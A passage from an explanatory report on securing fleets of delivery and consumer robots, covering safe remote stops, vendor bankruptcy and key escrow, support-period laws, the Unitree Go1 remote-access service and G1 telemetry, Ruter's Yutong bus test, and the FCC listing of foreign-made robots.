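or eight weeks, about as long as Enercon needed to reconnect 95% of its turbines. The average robot is out of service for about 20 working days, which at 20 deliveries a day adds up to 4 million missed deliveries. The estimate also assumes that the technicians have enough spare parts. If half the robots need a new main board, the company needs 5,000 of them, and few companies keep that many in stock.

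The network is the main limit on forced recovery. Sending a 2 GB system image to each of the 500 robots in a depot takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If recovery works on 95% of a 10,000-robot fleet, technicians still have 500 robots to repair, which takes two days. This is a strong reason to pay for the extra hardware before production, since nobody can add it to a broken robot remotely.

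### When a remote stop is itself a danger

Stopping every suspect robot immediately can cause accidents, and about 100 of the detector's 109 alarms are for healthy robots. If 2% of the robots are crossing a road at any moment, stopping all 109 at once leaves about two of them in the road. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a humanoid may fall too, possibly onto the person it was helping.

A remote stop should therefore normally make the robot drive to the nearest safe place and park. The emergency stop is separate and has to work without the network. Parking is harder to rely on when an intruder controls the main computer, because the motor gateway can only brake. The operator then has to choose between stopping the robot in the road and letting it keep moving when the intruder may be driving it. I would brake in most cases and send someone to move the robot.

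The stop command also needs stricter permissions than other commands. A dispatcher acting alone might be allowed to stop up to five robots, while a larger stop would need a second person's approval and reach the fleet in groups. At 500 robots a minute, the whole fleet would get the command within 20 minutes, which gives staff time to cancel a false one. That is too slow if an attacker is already steering robots into people, so the two approvers need a way to skip the delay.

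Robots also need a rule for what to do when they lose contact, because an attacker can cut them off without sending any command. Enercon's turbines kept running safely in automatic mode after the attack on the modems, according to Evwind. If they had been designed to shut down when they lost contact, the attack could have taken up to 11 gigawatts of generating capacity off the grid. A delivery robot that loses contact should finish crossing the road, pull over and wait, rather than freeze where it is or carry on for weeks.

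## Planning for the end of support and for distrust of the vendor

A delivery robot can wait at the kerb if it loses contact with its servers for an hour, but if its maker goes out of business, it may lose both the connection and security updates permanently. The update channel also becomes a problem if the owner stops trusting a maker that is still in business. Signature checks don't help then, because the maker can sign a harmful update.

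### Four robot makers that closed or changed hands

In December 2024 Embodied, which made a $799 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie's conversations ran on Embodied's cloud, so the robots were about to stop working. The company then released OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer, along with an update that lets the robot connect to that server. Owners had to get the update before Embodied's servers shut down, and the home server still relied on another company's language model.

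The German company Vorwerk closed its vacuum maker, Neato, in 2023 and promised to keep Neato's cloud services running for at least five years. In October 2025 Vorwerk told owners of the vacuums that the services were ending, partly because of new security rules. The vacuums still clean when someone presses the button, but owners can no longer control them from the app.

K-Scale Labs, an American humanoid start-up, closed in November 2025, cancelled orders for its K-Bot and refunded deposits. It had published its designs and code, so other people can continue the work, though no one is obliged to. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuums, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese contract manufacturer, Picea, took it over. iRobot said the app and product support would continue. Its customers continued to receive updates, but Picea now controls the company that signs them.

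Embodied could help its customers because it still had engineers, servers and signing keys for a few weeks. A maker that closes overnight has no time for this, and a liquidator may sell its signing keys with its other assets. The maker's domain names can also lapse. A stranger could then register the domain that the robots contact for updates, obtain a valid certificate for it and answer their requests. Robots that check signatures would reject malicious software from the stranger, but they might still send their maps and status reports.

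### Who can update a robot after its maker has gone

The delivery company has six main ways to prepare, and each creates a risk of its own.

| Remedy | What it provides | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Support paid for in advance | Security fixes for an agreed period | The money runs out, or nobody who knows the software is left |
| Escrow of code and keys | Another company can take over the updates | A thief steals the keys from the escrow agent |
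| Keys installed by the owner | The owner can choose who writes updates | A thief or a previous owner installs a key |
| Offline operation | The robot works without the maker's cloud | Known flaws remain, and someone reconnects the robot |
| Wiping and resale | The old owner's data and access disappear | The wipe is incomplete, or the robot can't be set up again |
| Removal from the network | Remote attackers lose their route in | The robot may lose the functions it was bought for |

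Paying for support gets harder as a fleet shrinks. Suppose security fixes for the delivery robots cost $1 million a year, mostly in salaries. With 10,000 robots in service, that is $100 per robot. If the maker stops production and 833 robots retire every year, the cost reaches $1,200 per robot in the twelfth year. A maker in financial trouble will want to stop support long before then, so the buyer should ask for the support money to go into a separate fund that the maker's creditors can't claim.

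Under an escrow agreement, an independent agent stores what a successor would need and releases it if the maker fails. This includes the source code, build tools, cloud software, internet addresses and a way to sign updates. The agent should build the current version once a year and check that its hash matches that of the software on the robots. Otherwise, a missing file may go unnoticed until after the maker goes bankrupt.

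If each copy of a signing key has a 2% chance of being stolen per year, as in the earlier example, giving the agent a copy raises the chance of at least one theft within 12 years from 21.5% to 38.4%. It is safer to give the agent and the delivery company one root key each and the maker two, and to let any two of the four approve new keys. If everyone replaces their keys yearly, a thief has about a 2.8% chance over 12 years of getting two in the same year, compared with 1.4% under the two-of-three rule. Under this arrangement, the agent and the company can appoint a successor without the maker, but they could also take control from a maker that is still operating normally, so the contract has to say when they may use their keys.

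If owners can install their own keys, they don't need the agent. The robot should accept a new key only when someone presses a button behind a locked cover, and should erase its data and credentials first, so that a thief can't use the old owner's access. It should also show whose key it trusts every time it starts, because a second-hand robot might still trust a key that the seller kept. Most households would never use this option, but a company with 10,000 robots could hire engineers who would.

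Owners should erase the data stored on a robot before selling the machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found more than 8.4 GB of data on the Hookii mower, including logs, camera images and over 456 MB of three-dimensional maps of the property. The quickest reliable method is to encrypt the data from the start and then destroy the key. Before erasing anything, the seller should check that the robot can still be set up afterwards. If set-up requires a server that the maker has closed, a factory reset could leave the buyer with a robot that no longer works.

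### How long the law requires support

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets the strongest general rules. A maker must handle security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long the product is expected to be in use. The period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, and the maker must state the month and year it ends at the time of purchase. Five years of support would be hard to justify for a delivery robot designed to last 12 years. The law also covers cloud services that the product needs, so the maker would be responsible for a flaw like the one on DJI's broker.

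These duties apply to products placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027. The act does not guarantee a support period for a robot bought this month, so the buyer has to put one in the contract. The act does not cover cars, which have their own rules.

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A flaw with no known attacks, like the one SharkNinja left open for 131 days, would not have triggered these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a shared entry point for these and other incident reports, which would change where makers report but not how long they must support a robot.

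A maker that is closing has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it stops operating. The act can't make a bankrupt company write updates, so the fund and the escrow agreement are still worth having.

British rules in force since April 2024 require less. Makers of connected consumer products can't use universal default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. They can choose any length of time, and the rules mostly don't cover robots sold only to businesses.

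In the United States, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02 of February 2026 instead puts the duty on the user. It orders federal civilian agencies to remove routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks once the makers no longer support them, and allows up to 18 months for devices the agencies already have. Ageing routers have been taken over and used in botnets, which shows why such a rule is needed. The directive's definition of an edge device covers the router at a delivery robot's depot but not the robot itself, though a private operator could apply the same rule to both.

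### The remote-access service on Unitree's Go1

In March 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the service started whenever the robot did and opened a tunnel through the owner's router. Another Chinese company ran the service, and anyone with the right key to it could take full control of a connected Go1 and use it to reach other devices on the owner's network.

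Makris and Finisterre obtained a working key and tested it on each other's robots. CyberInsider reports that they counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected to the service. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but some were at American and Canadian universities, including MIT and Princeton.

Unitree disputes the word "backdoor". In a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company says that the service let customers operate their robots remotely, that anyone who logged in to the robot could see its files, and that the robots are offline unless the owner connects them. It blames hackers for illegally obtaining the key and says that very few Go1s were online, which can be true even if 1,919 had connected at some point. Unitree replaced the key within days and says it shut down the service on 29 March.

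It is unclear what Unitree intended. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, calling the flaw intentional. But Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether it was a surveillance tool or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". An operator faces the same danger either way, because the tunnel gives its user the same control. AHA! advised owners to disable the service on the robot itself, since Unitree could issue another key.

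### What the G1 sent and what researchers inferred

Later that year, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined what Unitree's G1 humanoid sends to the company's servers. On 9 September 2025 they recorded ten minutes of this data on the robot, just before encryption. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a report of about 4.5 KB containing battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services, and processor and memory use. The robot didn't notify the user or ask for consent.

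The researchers did not capture any sound, video or maps leaving the G1, and the paper states that their limited inspection couldn't confirm such transmissions. They inferred that the robot could be used for surveillance because its microphone, camera and laser data circulate inside it and it has software for streaming video to a cloud service. That is a reasonable concern about what the robot could do. However, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the full report on the same robot, lists audio and visual data among what the G1 was transmitting, which the shorter paper doesn't support.

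The paper's traffic figures are also inconsistent. A 4.6 KB report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, but the paper lists 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to the same server, over 8,000 times as much. At the higher rate, ten minutes of traffic would total about 77 MB instead of roughly 9 KB. The recording may have missed nearly all the traffic, or the higher figure may describe a short burst or be wrong.

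An owner can check by counting the bytes that pass through the router in a day. The reports alone would total about 1.3 MB, while a steady 1.03 megabits per second would total about 11 GB. That much traffic from an idle robot would need an explanation, though the count wouldn't show what the traffic contained.

Unitree responded that its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. The captured reports roughly match that description, though owners might not expect "health status" to include the torque of every joint. The company also said its servers are in Singapore or the customer's region, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues treat them as Chinese infrastructure whose data the state could obtain under Chinese law. Moving a server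 to Singapore wouldn't fully resolve that concern if staff in China can still read the data.

*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) summarises a video in which Benn Jordan found suspicious traffic from a Unitree robot dog to Chinese servers, apparently when the robot's software did not detect anyone watching. The article doesn't describe the contents of that traffic, so it is weaker evidence than the G1 recording.

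An owner who blocks the servers could also keep out fixes for flaws such as those in the G1's Bluetooth service, because the G1 also used those two servers to coordinate updates.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested what a maker could do to a bus it had sold. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL into a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. Yutong could update its bus's software and run diagnostics over a mobile connection, which reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but found no evidence that it had done so. Yutong couldn't steer the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras weren't connected to the internet.

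Yutong replied that it follows the law where its buses operate and uses the data for maintenance and improvements. The VDL bus had no remote updates, so VDL couldn't use them to stop it. But a mechanic has to visit every bus to fix a software flaw, which can take a long time, as the Jeep recall of 2015 showed.

The Yutong bus's outside connection ran through one point, where Ruter could cut it off. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. It could use the same method on a bus from any country.

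### What the FCC listing blocks

The United States restricts robots by where they are made. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them there. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting that authorisation. The FCC (2026) explains that the law required the listing once a group of national security agencies had found that such robots pose an unacceptable risk.

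The definition covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (including any dock), operate at a distance from a person, and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. Pavement delivery robots fit it, and so do many robot vacuums and mowers, according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. It excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed factory arms, though the FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025.

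"Foreign" refers to where the robot is made, regardless of its maker's nationality. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. An American start-up that assembles robots in Ohio from mostly imported motors could therefore be covered.

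Owners can keep using robots they have already bought, and shops can keep importing and selling models that were authorised before the listing, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The listing also doesn't restrict purchases by the federal government. A separate bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

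The FCC's rules bar changes to listed equipment, which without a waiver would have blocked security patches for robots already in people's homes. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver applies only to robots authorised before the listing.

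That date comes early in a robot's life. If the delivery company's 10,000 robots are all foreign-made, about 8,300 of them will still be working when the waiver runs out, and one that enters service this month will have almost ten years left. Consumer Reports warns that owners might then stop receiving updates. The FCC will probably extend the waiver. It did so for drones and routers in May 2026, when its staff promised to recommend a permanent rule (FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026)). It has since proposed to write some of these waivers into its rules, but a buyer can't rely on that until the rules are adopted.

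Hardware changes are more restricted. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that an older model must stay identical to the version the FCC authorised unless the maker gets a waiver. Intel received the first waiver for robots in October, which allows changes to its factory vehicles for a year. A maker could therefore keep selling a robot that stores its key in an ordinary file, but would need a waiver to add a protected chip.

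Makers can also apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption. Applicants must describe their ownership and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists Husqvarna of Sweden, T-Robotics of South Korea and several American firms among the approved companies. The FCC added more exemptions in November.

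### Bans by origin and tests for every maker

The best argument for banning robots by country of origin is that a test examines only the software a robot has today. The maker can send different software tomorrow, perhaps to a single robot near a military base, and the maker's government may be able to force it to do so. A country that depends on foreign robots also risks losing its supply of parts and updates in a conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the listing, argues that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as hard to remove as foreign telecoms equipment did. It also welcomes the help the listing gives American manufacturers.

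However, the evidence behind the listing mostly concerns ordinary security flaws. According to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026), the determination on robots cites three published security reports: UniPwn, the Go1 service, and a researcher's access to thousands of household robots. The third sounds like the DJI Romo case, although the National Law Review places these robots in American homes and the Romo vacuums were in 24 countries. None of the three reports shows a government using such access. A competent tester could have found all three problems before the robots went on sale.

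Tests would also catch flaws that a ban based on country of origin misses. Ghost Robotics is an American company, and the control link on its Vision 60 had no encryption or authentication. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* compares six four-legged platforms and finds that their security varies widely with cost, update methods and intended customers. It also notes that outsiders can't check a maker's claims when the maker publishes no security documentation. A rule for every maker could start by requiring that documentation, and then require tests of credentials, permissions, update signatures and remote access.

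Tests are better at finding flaws that criminals could exploit, which the evidence suggests is the more common problem. Restrictions on a particular maker make more sense where a state might go to extraordinary lengths to compromise a robot, such as at power stations or barracks. The FCC's listing serves neither purpose especially well, because it covers a household mower from an allied country but lets shops keep selling any Unitree model that was already authorised. Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock told ClearanceJobs (2026) that blocking imports is a procurement policy presented as a security measure if there is no plan for the robots already in use.

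A stricter ban that also stopped updates would make existing robots less secure. If the robots have a known Bluetooth flaw that the foreign maker can no longer fix, any criminal nearby can exploit it. Such an attack is more likely than the attack by the maker that the ban is meant to prevent. A country that wants to stop the maker from updating its robots therefore needs someone else who can write and sign the fixes, or money to replace the robots.

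### Using robots from a maker the owner doesn't fully trust

An operator can limit the maker's power over its robots and still receive the maker's updates. The delivery company could run the Uptane director itself, so that the maker signs the software but the company decides which robots install it and when. The company could also require every update to appear in a public log, which makes it hard for the maker to send special software to one robot. It should supply the SIM cards and route all traffic through its own servers, where it can see what the robots send and cut the maker off. The maker's support staff would get access to one robot at a time, for an hour, after someone at the company approves it.

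Inspecting updates delays them, so the company still needs a fast way to install urgent fixes. It also can't expect to find a well-hidden backdoor in millions of lines of code. A hospital or an army may reasonably decide that the remaining risk is too high and buy from another vendor.

Before buying 10,000 robots, the company can use one to rehearse both the maker's bankruptcy and a loss of trust in the maker. For a week, it blocks the robot's access to all of the maker's servers and keeps the robot working in a closed yard. Staff record which functions fail and which addresses the robot tries to contact. Then they wipe the robot, try to set it up again without the maker, and try to install a harmless update signed with the agent's and the company's keys. If the update can't be installed, the company should find out why before it signs the contract.
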